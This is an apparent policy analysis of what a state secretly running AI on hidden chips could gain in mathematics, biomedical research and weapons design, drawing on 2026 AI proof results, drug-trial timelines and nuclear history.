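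In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, not an easier statement with the same name. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted every step. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

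The fastest check logged in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, went through the whole proof in three and a quarter minutes, using 64 processor threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. One ordinary server can do that without any AI chips.

A covert project could use the same method to check a proof of any length in secret, without outside experts, without anyone on the project understanding the argument, and without the weeks of human checking that the AES attack needed. But Lean can only check a claim that someone has stated exactly, and many questions a government cares about have no exact statement.

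### What the proof may have cost

The best clue to the compute required is an earlier project at Anthropic. In August, a team of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s, into Lean. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that the translation took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. Anthropic put the total at about six billion output tokens.

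At the same number of tokens per line, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would have taken about eight billion tokens. That many tokens would cost roughly $120,000 at Kimi K3's price, or $800,000 at the AES search's price of $100 per million. To write them in 11 days, a state would need about 400 copies running at 20 tokens a second each, which would take 40 chips at ten copies per chip. At the slowest measured speed, it would need about 650 copies.

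This guess covers only the cost of writing the proof down. Wiles had already found the proof that Claude translated, but somebody had to discover the Riemann proof first. Discovering it may have cost much more, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many attempts failed between August and November.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem, the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that OpenAI's agents reached the solution in 88 hours, building on earlier human research. The newsletter that published Williams' article had earlier reported that OpenAI spent millions on the solution. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI has used swarms of 10,000 agents. If a swarm of that size ran for the 88 hours, with each agent writing 20 tokens a second, it wrote about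 63 billion tokens. At the same two prices, those tokens would cost between $1 million and $6 million, which is consistent with the reported spending.

Ten thousand copies would need about 1,000 chips, so a state with 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents could probably run an effort on this scale every few days, if its model was good enough. A state with 16 chips would need most of a year to complete one.

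Such an effort may gain only a short lead. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier-Stokes problem than OpenAI's from about two months earlier.

### About 4,000 problems, mostly one prompt each

OpenAI's October release came from a much broader search. An unreleased model produced 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had tried roughly 4,000 problems. Almost every result came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

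Leech and colleagues went through the release a few days later. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27%. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, which are often easier to find than general proofs. For 42%, the release included a complete Lean proof, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

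The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that none of the three had a Lean proof. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. A project that relied on the results in secret would have good reason to insist on Lean proofs, because an error in one manuscript can spread to others.

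The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of OpenAI's chatbot. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole sweep cost $400,000 to $4 million. That is $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with any result, and $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. Sixteen chips running 160 copies could have done the sweep in two weeks to ten months.

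An earlier release suggests similar costs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the tokens needed to solve ten long-open problems would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) read the figure as $2,000 per problem, but noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried without success. The October release is more useful to a state planning its own search because it gives the number of attempts.

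However, the most important result in that release, the bound of 7/8 on the zeros of the zeta function, did not come from the sweep. OpenAI said it had used a different procedure but did not say how much computing it took. Leech and colleagues assume it was far more than three hours' worth.

### Why repeated attempts disappoint

It is tempting to use the sweep to work out how many attempts a hard problem needs. Suppose each try succeeds with chance p and the tries are independent. All n tries fail with chance (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

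1 − (1 − p)^n

The 372 results from 4,000 problems give a success rate of p = 0.093. If each try at a problem independently had that chance, ten tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.907^10, or 62%. Fifty tries would raise the probability to 99% and cost $5,000 to $50,000. On this reasoning, a state could get a proof of almost any theorem it wanted for that amount.

The reasoning fails because 9.3% is an average over problems of very different difficulty. Suppose the model would solve 372 of the 4,000 problems every time and could never solve the rest. One try at each problem would still give 9.3%, but more tries would add nothing.

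The truth is probably somewhere in between. For example, tries might succeed nine times out of ten on 5% of problems, three times out of ten on another 15%, and about once in 270 on the other 80%. The average success rate would again be 9.3%. The table gives the share of problems that at least one try would solve.

| Tries per problem | Every problem equally hard | Mixed difficulty | Easy or impossible |
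|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 62% | 23% | 9.3% |
| 50 | 99% | 34% | 9.3% |

However p varies across the problems, the real share is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^n over all of them, which is never higher than the same formula gives for the average p. The first column of results is therefore the best case.

Each failed try is also evidence that a problem is hard. In the mixed example, after ten failed tries a problem almost certainly belongs to the hardest group, and the eleventh try has about a 0.5% chance of success. People have already failed many times to solve any famous open problem, so a project that picks one should expect to start with a low p.

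Copies of the same model also tend to fail together, because they learned from the same papers and tend to favor the same approaches, as happened in the early runs on AES, which gave up. If the model treats a promising route as a dead end, a thousand copies with the same prompt may all avoid it. Different prompts, a second model or copies that read each other's notes can help. A longer attempt can also reach ideas that many short ones never would. A change of this kind may explain why Claude failed on the Riemann hypothesis in August and succeeded in November, but Anthropic has not said whether the difference was a better model, more computing or Alpöge's guidance.

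The formula is much more reliable for estimating the chance of solving at least one of several problems. If a state picks fifty problems at random from a list like OpenAI's and tries each once, the chance of at least one result is about 99%. An intelligence agency that wants a way into any one of fifty foreign systems is in a similar position, although its targets may be harder than the problems on OpenAI's list. But an agency that has to read one particular cipher, or a government that needs one particular theorem, gets no benefit from solving 49 other problems.

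### How often chosen problems fall

OpenAI picked the problems in the sweep. Tests in which someone else picks the problems are a better guide for a state that has to solve whatever problem it is given.

First Proof, from February 2026, was such a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* describes how eleven mathematicians took ten unpublished problems from their own research and gave AI developers one week to solve them. OpenAI judged at least five of its attempts likely to be correct, after first counting six. Half is impressive, and models have improved a great deal since. But the mathematicians had already solved all ten, so every problem had an answer that a specialist could find, whereas a state usually can't be sure that its problem has a solution. OpenAI also thought that one university department with the right expertise could conceivably solve many of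 the ten in a week.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and counts how many have been resolved. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

The ranking depends on what mathematicians write about rather than on what AI finds easy, so it should be much less biased than a company's list of its own successes. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, which gives little support to the idea that AI solves problems mostly by finding counterexamples.

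About a third of the famous problems were solved within half a year, so a state could reasonably pick one hard problem and hope to solve it. But a hidden project's odds would probably be worse than one in three. The count covers the combined results of several companies and thousands of mathematicians, who used far more chips than a state could hide. It also doesn't show how many tries each solution took. People may have already spent a lot of computing on some of the 68 remaining problems without solving them.

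The count also makes a covert attempt look less necessary. Developers operating legally published these solutions, and any government can read them for free. A covert project would make sense only for a result that others were unlikely to find or publish soon and that had some practical use.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A faster way to multiply matrices sounds like one of the most useful results in mathematics. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and most of the arithmetic in an AI model is multiplying them. If a state could do this with half the work, its hidden chips might match twice as many legal ones. Outsiders couldn't see the improvement, because it would only be software.

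The ordinary method for multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n^3 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power that any method can approach as the tables grow. It cannot be lower than 2, because the answer alone has n^2 entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. By 2024 mathematicians had proved that it is at most about 2.371.

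OpenAI settled the question in two steps, as Maier describes. On October 2, 2026, it released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for complex numbers. Outside researchers soon proved this again and extended it to other number systems. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave a version that spells out the steps of the algorithm. On November 24, OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

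The November argument is a proof by contradiction. If a faster method existed, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the items in a list are different. OpenAI also proved that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so the faster method cannot exist.

Lean has checked the value of the exponent for methods that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The manuscript also allows division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Go Check Yourself, a group that rebuilds formal proofs, compiled the code independently and ran it through two checkers, which both accepted it.

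Even so, Maier expects no change in practical computing. The exponent describes how the work grows as the tables become larger and larger. The actual number of operations is C × n^2.25, where C is a constant that the exponent leaves out and that can be enormous. The new method beats the ordinary one only when

C × n^2.25 < n^3, which means n > C^(4/3)

If C were 1,000, for example, the new method would be better for tables with more than 10,000 rows, which is a realistic size for an AI model. If C were a million, it would be better only above 100 million rows. A table of that size has 10^16 entries. At one byte per entry, it would fill the memory of 125,000 H100s, more than the upper figure for what a state might hide at one site. The record-breaking methods of recent decades have had constants so large that nobody uses the methods.

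Operation counts also leave out much of what makes a real machine fast or slow. AI chips have circuits built for the ordinary method, which is simple and regular. A cleverer method may need to move numbers more often, or may lose precision through rounding. Fewer multiplications might also save very little time when a model writes text, since memory is usually the bottleneck.

The November proof does show that, for tables of any size n, every method needs at least n^2.25 ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000, this is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method. Ignoring additions, the theorem therefore leaves room for a 2,000-fold improvement, but it doesn't provide a method that comes close. A secret search for a method that is 30% faster on an actual chip would be worth more to a state than knowing the exponent, though such a method would not be considered a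 great discovery.

### Which theorems a state would hide

The Riemann hypothesis has even less immediate use. People who needed it for a calculation could already assume it was true, and many did. One of its best-known applications is a test for whether a number is prime, which becomes certain rather than just very reliable if a generalized form of the hypothesis holds. Alpöge's proof covers that form, but computers already find large primes quickly with tests whose chance of error is negligible. Leech and colleagues likewise rate the practical value of OpenAI's weaker result on the zeta function as "none".

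In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. His example is a new method for computing the Fourier transform, which computers use constantly to process signals. It improves on the old method in theory, but by so little that he does not expect anyone to use it soon. He also thinks that people who dwell on the lack of practical implications misunderstand mathematics. He expects researchers to find all sorts of new uses, some practical, once they understand the ideas in the 372 sets of results.

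This is a good argument for doing mathematics, but a weaker one for doing it in secret. The uses Aaronson has in mind come after many people have read the work, understood it and tried it on their own problems. A hidden project would have to do all of that with its own staff and copies of the model, while a rival could publish the same theorem and let anyone work on it.

Secrecy can delay rivals because they do not know there is anything to find. After OpenAI announced the exponent of 9/4, other researchers had both the answer and OpenAI's argument, and they produced their own proofs of the upper bound within weeks. If OpenAI had kept quiet, they might have kept trying to reach an exponent of 2. But the delay has strategic value only if the holder can use the theorem in the meantime.

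A state would therefore gain most from a method that works at the sizes people actually use and can run immediately on the state's own computers, such as a practical way to factor 2,048-bit numbers. But like most strategic needs, this is a single problem specified in advance, and it may have no solution.

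## Biology and medicine: fast hypotheses and slow trials

A computer can check even a very long Lean proof in a few minutes. To check an idea in biology, people usually have to grow cells, treat animals or follow patients for months, and extra copies of a model do little to speed that up. For example, a laboratory spent most of a decade working out an explanation that a Google system reached in two days. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to get from a new drug target to a candidate drug in about 18 months, but it doesn't expect approval before 2030.

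### Two days for a ten-year question

In early 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that run on Gemini models. Some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. The system then ranks the hypotheses in a tournament, rewrites the best ones and starts again. A scientist sets the goal and can steer the work.

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried the system in 2024. His group studies cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel much as phages do, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of tail fits only some bacteria. A cf-PICI can build a head but has to get a tail from somewhere else, yet the same cf-PICIs turn up in many species. Penadés asked the system how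 they had reached so many species.

Within two days it returned five ranked hypotheses. The first was that cf-PICIs take tails from many different phages, which lets them enter many different bacteria. Penadés's group had reached the same conclusion through years of experiments but had not yet published it. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), he emailed Google to check whether anyone had accessed his computer, and no one had. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the five hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

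The researchers asked a question they had already answered because a new answer could take years to validate, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*.

Even a very small hidden stock of chips could probably support this kind of thinking. If the system used a billion tokens, as the AES search did, 16 chips running 160 copies could have produced the five hypotheses in about four days.

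### How much of the answer was already in print

The result is less impressive than it first sounds. According to the New Scientist article *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, the system received the question along with a 2023 paper by Penadés's group on how these elements take phage tails. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said. In 2023, the group thought that an element could use tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but it later discovered that an element could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system may have found the right answer because it did not apply the restriction that the biologists believed in.

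*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, states that the system had "only minimal background information". This seems to understate what the system was given, because the prompt included the 2023 paper.

A covert project would not need original ideas. Claude's attack on HAWK also combined published results, and it worked. But in biology those results come from laboratories, and without the experiments behind the 2023 paper, the system would have had far less to combine. Experiments therefore limit which ideas a model can reach, as well as how quickly anyone can test them.

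It is also hard to say how much of the decade an early answer would have saved. Google DeepMind says it would have saved years, which is plausible because the group could have gone straight to the right experiments. The group would still have had to do those experiments before other biologists believed the answer.

### Tests in 2026

The liver results that Google DeepMind describes are better evidence, because nobody knew the answer in advance. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two candidates based on his own reading and expertise, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration.

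Five drugs is a very small sample, though. If two of the five were going to work anyway and the lists had been drawn at random, both would have been on the system's list 30% of the time.

The *Nature* paper also covers acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs, scientists chose which ones to test, and some inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such results show only that the system generated candidates that received laboratory support under expert guidance. Many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish don't help patients. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) adds that most of the hypotheses were straightforward claims that a certain drug would work for a certain disease.

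In a much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can tell good ideas from bad ones. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from recent papers, mostly in biology and medicine, and asked the scientists who wrote those papers to rate the hypotheses. Usable answers came from 5,259 scientists. The hypotheses from reasoning models were about as varied as the scientists' own. But when AI models rated the hypotheses, they scored almost everything as fairly good, while the experts marked weak ideas harshly. No AI judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

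The models also rarely proposed that an expected effect was absent. Scientists proposed this in only 0.8% of papers, and in nine out of ten of those cases no model did. A laboratory that is never warned that something probably has no effect will waste a lot of time.

Poor judgement greatly reduces the value of generating more ideas. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and a judge picks the best of n ideas. If the judge's scores have a correlation of r with true quality, the expected quality of its choice is

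r × m(n) standard deviations above average

where m(n) is the average height of the best of n random draws from the curve. It is about 1.5 for ten draws, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.9 for ten thousand. With r = 0.35, a judge choosing from 10,000 ideas gets one about 1.3 standard deviations above average. A perfect judge would do better than that with only ten.

This calculation treats the experts' opinions as the truth, though experts can be wrong, and the AI judges in the study date from 2025. Training can also improve an AI's judgement. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small open model on the scientists' ratings, and it matched the scientists' preferences better than reviewers matched each other. But the only really reliable test of a biological idea is an experiment.

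### Rentosertib, from target to patients

Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is a good case for measuring how long it takes to get from a hypothesis through clinical trials, because AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis.

At the end of 2019, Insilico identified the protein TNIK as a promising target. It had a candidate drug about 18 months later, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. A first trial then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers, and a second trial in China gave similar results.

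The mid-stage trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, enrolled 71 patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes four groups of equal size, three on different doses of the drug and one on a placebo, for 12 weeks. Patients kept taking their usual medicines. Doctors measured how much air each patient could force out after a deep breath, which normally declines as the disease progresses. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Rare side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

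That is promising, but each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. The trial was designed mainly to test safety. *AI Meets IPF* notes that several other drugs for this disease have failed in late-stage trials over the past decade.

Insilico therefore needed a bigger trial. In late 2024 it hoped to start one with about 270 patients by the second half of 2025, according to the trade publication GEN. The trial it eventually designed has 320 patients, the first of whom received a dose in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Each patient will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks.

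*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the company's planned dates, with approval in September 2030, four years after the first dose. The table combines these dates with the earlier history.

| Stage | Period | Months | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate drug | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 | 14% |
| Further laboratory work, early and mid-stage trials, planning | Mid-2021 to September 2026 | 63 | 49% |
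| Recruiting patients for the final trial | To November 2028 | 26 | 20% |
| Treating the last patients to join | To November 2029 | 12 | 9% |
| Analysis and application | To March 2030 | 4 | 3% |
| Regulator's review | To September 2030 | 6 | 5% |

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI helps a great deal until there is a candidate drug, but "after that, you’re moving with the speed of traffic."

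### What faster thinking would save

If a model speeds up a share f of a project by a factor of s and leaves the rest alone, the whole project gets faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

For rentosertib, f is less than 0.14, because the first 18 months included making molecules and testing them in animals. Even if a covert model had done that whole stage instantly, the project would have taken a little over nine years instead of almost eleven, which is only 1.16 times as fast.

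A good model could also help with some later stages by writing the application, analysing the results and suggesting where to find patients. Better planning might also have avoided part of the delay before the final trial. If analysis, application and review all took no time, Insilico would save another ten months. More hospitals could shorten the 26 months of recruitment, but the trial already needs about 50 sites, and a model can't supply more patients with a fairly rare disease. The 52 weeks of treatment would stay the same.

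Thinking probably accounts for an even smaller share of the money. Suppose it costs $50,000 to treat and monitor each patient for a year. The final trial would cost $16 million, or 160 times the API cost of the attack on HAWK. If a state spent ten times as much on inference as Anthropic did for HAWK, that would still be only about a sixteenth of the cost of this one trial.

### Better ideas and fewer experiments

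These calculations estimate how much sooner one successful drug could have arrived. They leave out the drugs that fail, and better ideas could matter most by reducing those failures. If each candidate has a chance p of succeeding, a company needs an average of 1/p candidates for each success. If AI raised that chance from one in ten to one in two, the average would fall from ten candidates to two, and the cost of trials for each new drug might fall by 80%.

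The time would fall by much less. Companies often test several candidates in parallel, so the failed ones do not always delay the drug that works, and that drug still has to go through every stage.

Laboratory research leaves more room to save time because it often proceeds in rounds, with the results of each experiment deciding the next. Ten three-week rounds take 30 weeks, however many robots or copies of a model are available. A scientist or model that chose better experiments might need only five rounds and finish in 15 weeks. Peltz's liver test suggests that such a saving is possible, since working from the system's list would have led him to a useful drug sooner. The test is too small to show how large the saving usually is.

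Starting with existing drugs, as Co-Scientist did for liver fibrosis and leukaemia, can also shorten the later stages, because doctors already know a lot about these drugs' safety. A team that cared mainly about speed could tell its model to look only for ideas that need little follow-on work, although this would rule out most new medicines.

### Automated laboratories

Robots can do some of the laboratory work. As early as 2008, the laboratory robots Adam and Eve tested substances on yeast cells, evaluated the results and chose what to try next, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). Language models can now do more of the reasoning between experiments. Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, searches the literature, suggests experiments, interprets certain kinds of biological data and revises its hypotheses.

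Automation helps most when the experiments are short, similar and numerous. A robot can work through the night and run hundreds of samples in parallel. Because the laboratory can then test more ideas, it can also get more use out of a source that is poor at picking the good ones.

Google DeepMind has good reason to be optimistic about its own agents, but it thinks the gap between proposing ideas and validating them is widening in most fields. It describes automated laboratories as expensive, suited only to some fields and still early in development. Cells also need time to grow, and chemical reactions need time to finish. The company has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and is paying outside scientists to test hypotheses that its agents helped to produce. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a network of automated facilities. Both are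 spending on laboratories because more ideas would otherwise only add to the backlog of untested ones.

Laboratory capacity may matter more than the number of copies for a state with a hidden model, because a model running on sixteen chips could generate far more hypotheses in a month than a national institute could test in a year.

### What a state could gain in secret

The model's role in medical research would at least be easy to hide. A government scientist could present the model's hypothesis as her own, and the hospitals running the trial would have no reason to ask where the idea came from.

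But a head start in ideas gives little advantage on its own. If two countries each need nine years to turn the same idea into a drug, the one that thinks of it three months earlier will finish three months earlier. A rival with more laboratories or quicker access to patients could easily make up the difference. Results published along the way would also help the rival. Insilico's target, for example, was in the scientific literature years before the final trial began.

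The state could probably get similar ideas without breaking any agreement. In May 2026, Google began offering Co-Scientist to individual researchers through a tool called Hypothesis Generation, according to Google DeepMind (2026). A covert model would have to be much better than such tools to justify the risk, and its better ideas would still have to go through the same slow trials.

A government could skip some of the steps. Waiving its own regulator's review would bring rentosertib forward by about six months. Skipping the final trial would save much more time, but then nobody would know whether the drug worked. The other drugs for this disease that failed at that stage had also looked good enough to test.

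## Weapons design: the Los Alamos argument and the nuclear record

New weapons usually need years of testing after someone has the idea, and then a factory has to make them. AI may still have made the ideas easier to produce. Generous, Cook and Pruet, who all have posts at Los Alamos, argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that a state can now make thousands of poor attempts at some military problems, where it could once make only a few good ones. Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs, and their history is a good test of this argument because small groups had some of the decisive ideas and enormous organisations turned them into weapons.

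### The price of a long shot

The argument covers well-defined problems that need experts from several fields but whose solutions are easy to check. Generous and colleagues mention algorithms for breaking codes, new ways to identify submarines and the design of one kind of explosive charge, and say that about a dozen other such problems matter for national security.

Their worked example is codebreaking. Six mathematicians from different fields each earn $20,000 a month, and a very efficient team might have one promising idea a year. That comes to $1.44 million, which they round down to about a million dollars, for one idea that is unlikely to work. They estimate that an AI system could generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. AI is then worth using even if each of its attempts has only a tiny fraction of the human team's chance of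 success.

A short calculation gives the size of that fraction. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. AI is therefore the cheaper source of successes when

p(AI) ÷ p(human) > c(AI) ÷ c(human)

A thousand attempts cost $300, or 30 cents each. AI is more cost-effective than the team if its chance of success per attempt is more than about one three-millionth of the team's.

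But at Kimi K3's price, 30 cents buys only about 20,000 tokens of output, or 15,000 words. The AI successes of 2026 cost far more. OpenAI's sweep of 4,000 mathematical problems cost roughly $100 to $1,000 per problem, and Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and reduced AES cost about $100,000 each.

The cost of checking an idea matters even more, because a state has to pay it whether the idea came from a person or a machine. The table shows what fraction of the human team's chance of success an AI attempt needs before AI is the cheaper option, assuming the team's idea costs $1 million.

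| Cost of one AI attempt | Free checks | $10,000 per check | $1 million per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 (the Los Alamos example) | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| $100 to $1,000 (OpenAI's sweep) | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 90 | 1 in 2 |
| $100,000 (HAWK and AES) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 2 |

When checking an idea is free, only the cost of coming up with it matters. If each check costs $1 million, the AI's ideas have to be at least half as good as the experts', and testing a thousand of them would cost $1 billion. The argument is therefore strong for codes but weak for anything that someone has to build and fire to test.

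Simulation can move a problem from the right of the table towards the left by replacing tests with computation. Generous and colleagues point out that AI is making simulations much faster. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, reportedly runs 45,000 times faster than traditional methods, a gain that better hardware alone would not have delivered until about 2045. They treat weather as representative of the simulations behind modern weapons, but weather models can learn from decades of daily global observations. Weapons designers have far less data, and most states have none.

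### What 100,000 agents would need

In the same paper, Generous and colleagues argue for scale. They expect strategic advantage to depend less on scarce experts and more on abundant computing power. They know of no theory that predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer could discover, so they think the United States has to try it to find out. They also guess that adversaries already use large supercomputers, or soon will, to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of candidate breakthroughs in military technology every week. They propose a comparable machine for the American national laboratories. Los Alamos would benefit from that, which is a reason for some caution about their argument, though it may still be right.

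These numbers are large for a laboratory, but a hidden stock of chips could handle them. At ten copies per chip, 100,000 agents would need about 10,000 chips, roughly the number in the smallest site that outsiders can reliably detect. Tens of thousands of attempts a week would need far fewer. If each attempt were as short as those in the codebreaking example, 160 copies on 16 chips could make almost 14,000 a day. Evaluating the attempts might well take a supercomputer, but a state with an advanced weapons programme already has one.

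A small stock of chips is therefore enough to search for a flaw, though perhaps not to find it before a rival does. Suppose two states look for the same flaw with equally good models, and every attempt by either has the same small chance of finding it. Each state's chance of finding the flaw first then equals its share of all the attempts. A state with 10,000 hidden chips would have about a 1% chance against a rival that devoted a million chips to the search. Its chance would rise to about 80% if the rival devoted only 2,560, the number in the machine on which Los Alamos first ran OpenAI's models.

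Only the computing that the rival spends on that problem counts, and most legal AI chips will be used to write software and answer customers' questions. A rival could redirect them if it knew what to look for, but a covert project would try to keep that hidden.

Pruet has since taken up this question at OpenAI as the lead author of *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). The paper includes interviews with senior American security officials and lists the technical questions that matter most to them. One is whether AI will make significant discoveries inside a data centre with very little for outsiders to observe. Another is whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster. Pruet and colleagues don't claim to know the answer to either.

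### Three physicists and a plutonium plant

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, began testing how much expertise it takes to design an atomic bomb. It asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons to design one. They could use only unclassified publications, with some help from the laboratory's computers. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment. "Nth country" was then the term for whichever state might get the bomb next. The experiment lasted from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

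The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has collected what the government has released about the project. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work, Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the project took three, partly because the physicists chose a harder type of design than they needed, which they found more appealing to work on. The total effort was "three man years". The supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret through a facial expression.

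The official verdict was that they had succeeded, and a State Department notice called the result a workable design. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer on the committee, told Dobson that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang" if built. Nobody built it, so the verdict rests on the judgement of experienced designers, not a test.

The same documents give rough costs for the rest of the project. A plant to make the nuclear material would typically have cost $60 million, or about $600 million in today's money. Running it would have taken several hundred people and about $10 million a year. If a physicist cost $30,000 a year in the 1960s, including overheads, the design cost $90,000, or 0.15% of the price of the plant.

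A covert model that produced the design at no cost would have saved a small country only that 0.15%. It might not have saved any time either, because the physicists could have worked while other people built the plant. The experiment is often cited as evidence that weapon ideas are dangerously easy to come by. But if three good graduates can do the design work, that is a reason for a state not to hide AI chips for this purpose.

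This argument has limits. Unlike the designers of the first bomb, the physicists knew that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of published research to draw on. They were also in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank doubted that just any three could have done it. Most importantly, their conclusion covered only a basic atomic bomb. They wrote of the hydrogen bomb that "we see no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing".

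### An idea in 1951 and a test in 1952

The hydrogen bomb is the best nuclear example of a single idea that mattered. Edward Teller had been thinking about such a weapon since 1942, and in January 1950 President Truman publicly ordered the government to continue work on it. Calculations later that year showed that the design Teller favoured would not work. In early 1951 he and the mathematician Stanisław Ulam found a different approach, which won over many scientists who had doubted the project. The United States tested the new design in the Pacific on November 1, 1952, about 20 months after Teller and Ulam's joint report.

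This looks like work that a few copies of an AI model could do. A few people had looked for an approach on and off for nine years, and two of them then described it in one report. A model that found it in 1946 might have brought the weapon forward by several years.

But the work that followed took a great many people. About 11,650 took part in the test, including 9,350 from the armed forces. The device weighed around 80 tons, far too much for any bomber of the time, and the United States did not have weapons it could deliver until 1954. The government built the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina to supply materials for later bombs, with about 38,500 construction workers at the peak. It had decided to build the plant in 1950, before anyone knew how to design the weapon. The 20 months therefore show how fast an idea can be put into practice in a country that had been making atomic bombs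 for six years and had already started to expand its factories.

| Project | The idea or design | Turning it into a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic bombs, 1942–1945 | Los Alamos, with several thousand staff and about 4% of the spending | About 130,000 workers on the whole project at its peak; over 80% of the spending went on the two sites that made the nuclear material |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1951–1952 | Two main authors | About 11,650 people at the test; 38,500 building one plant for later bombs |
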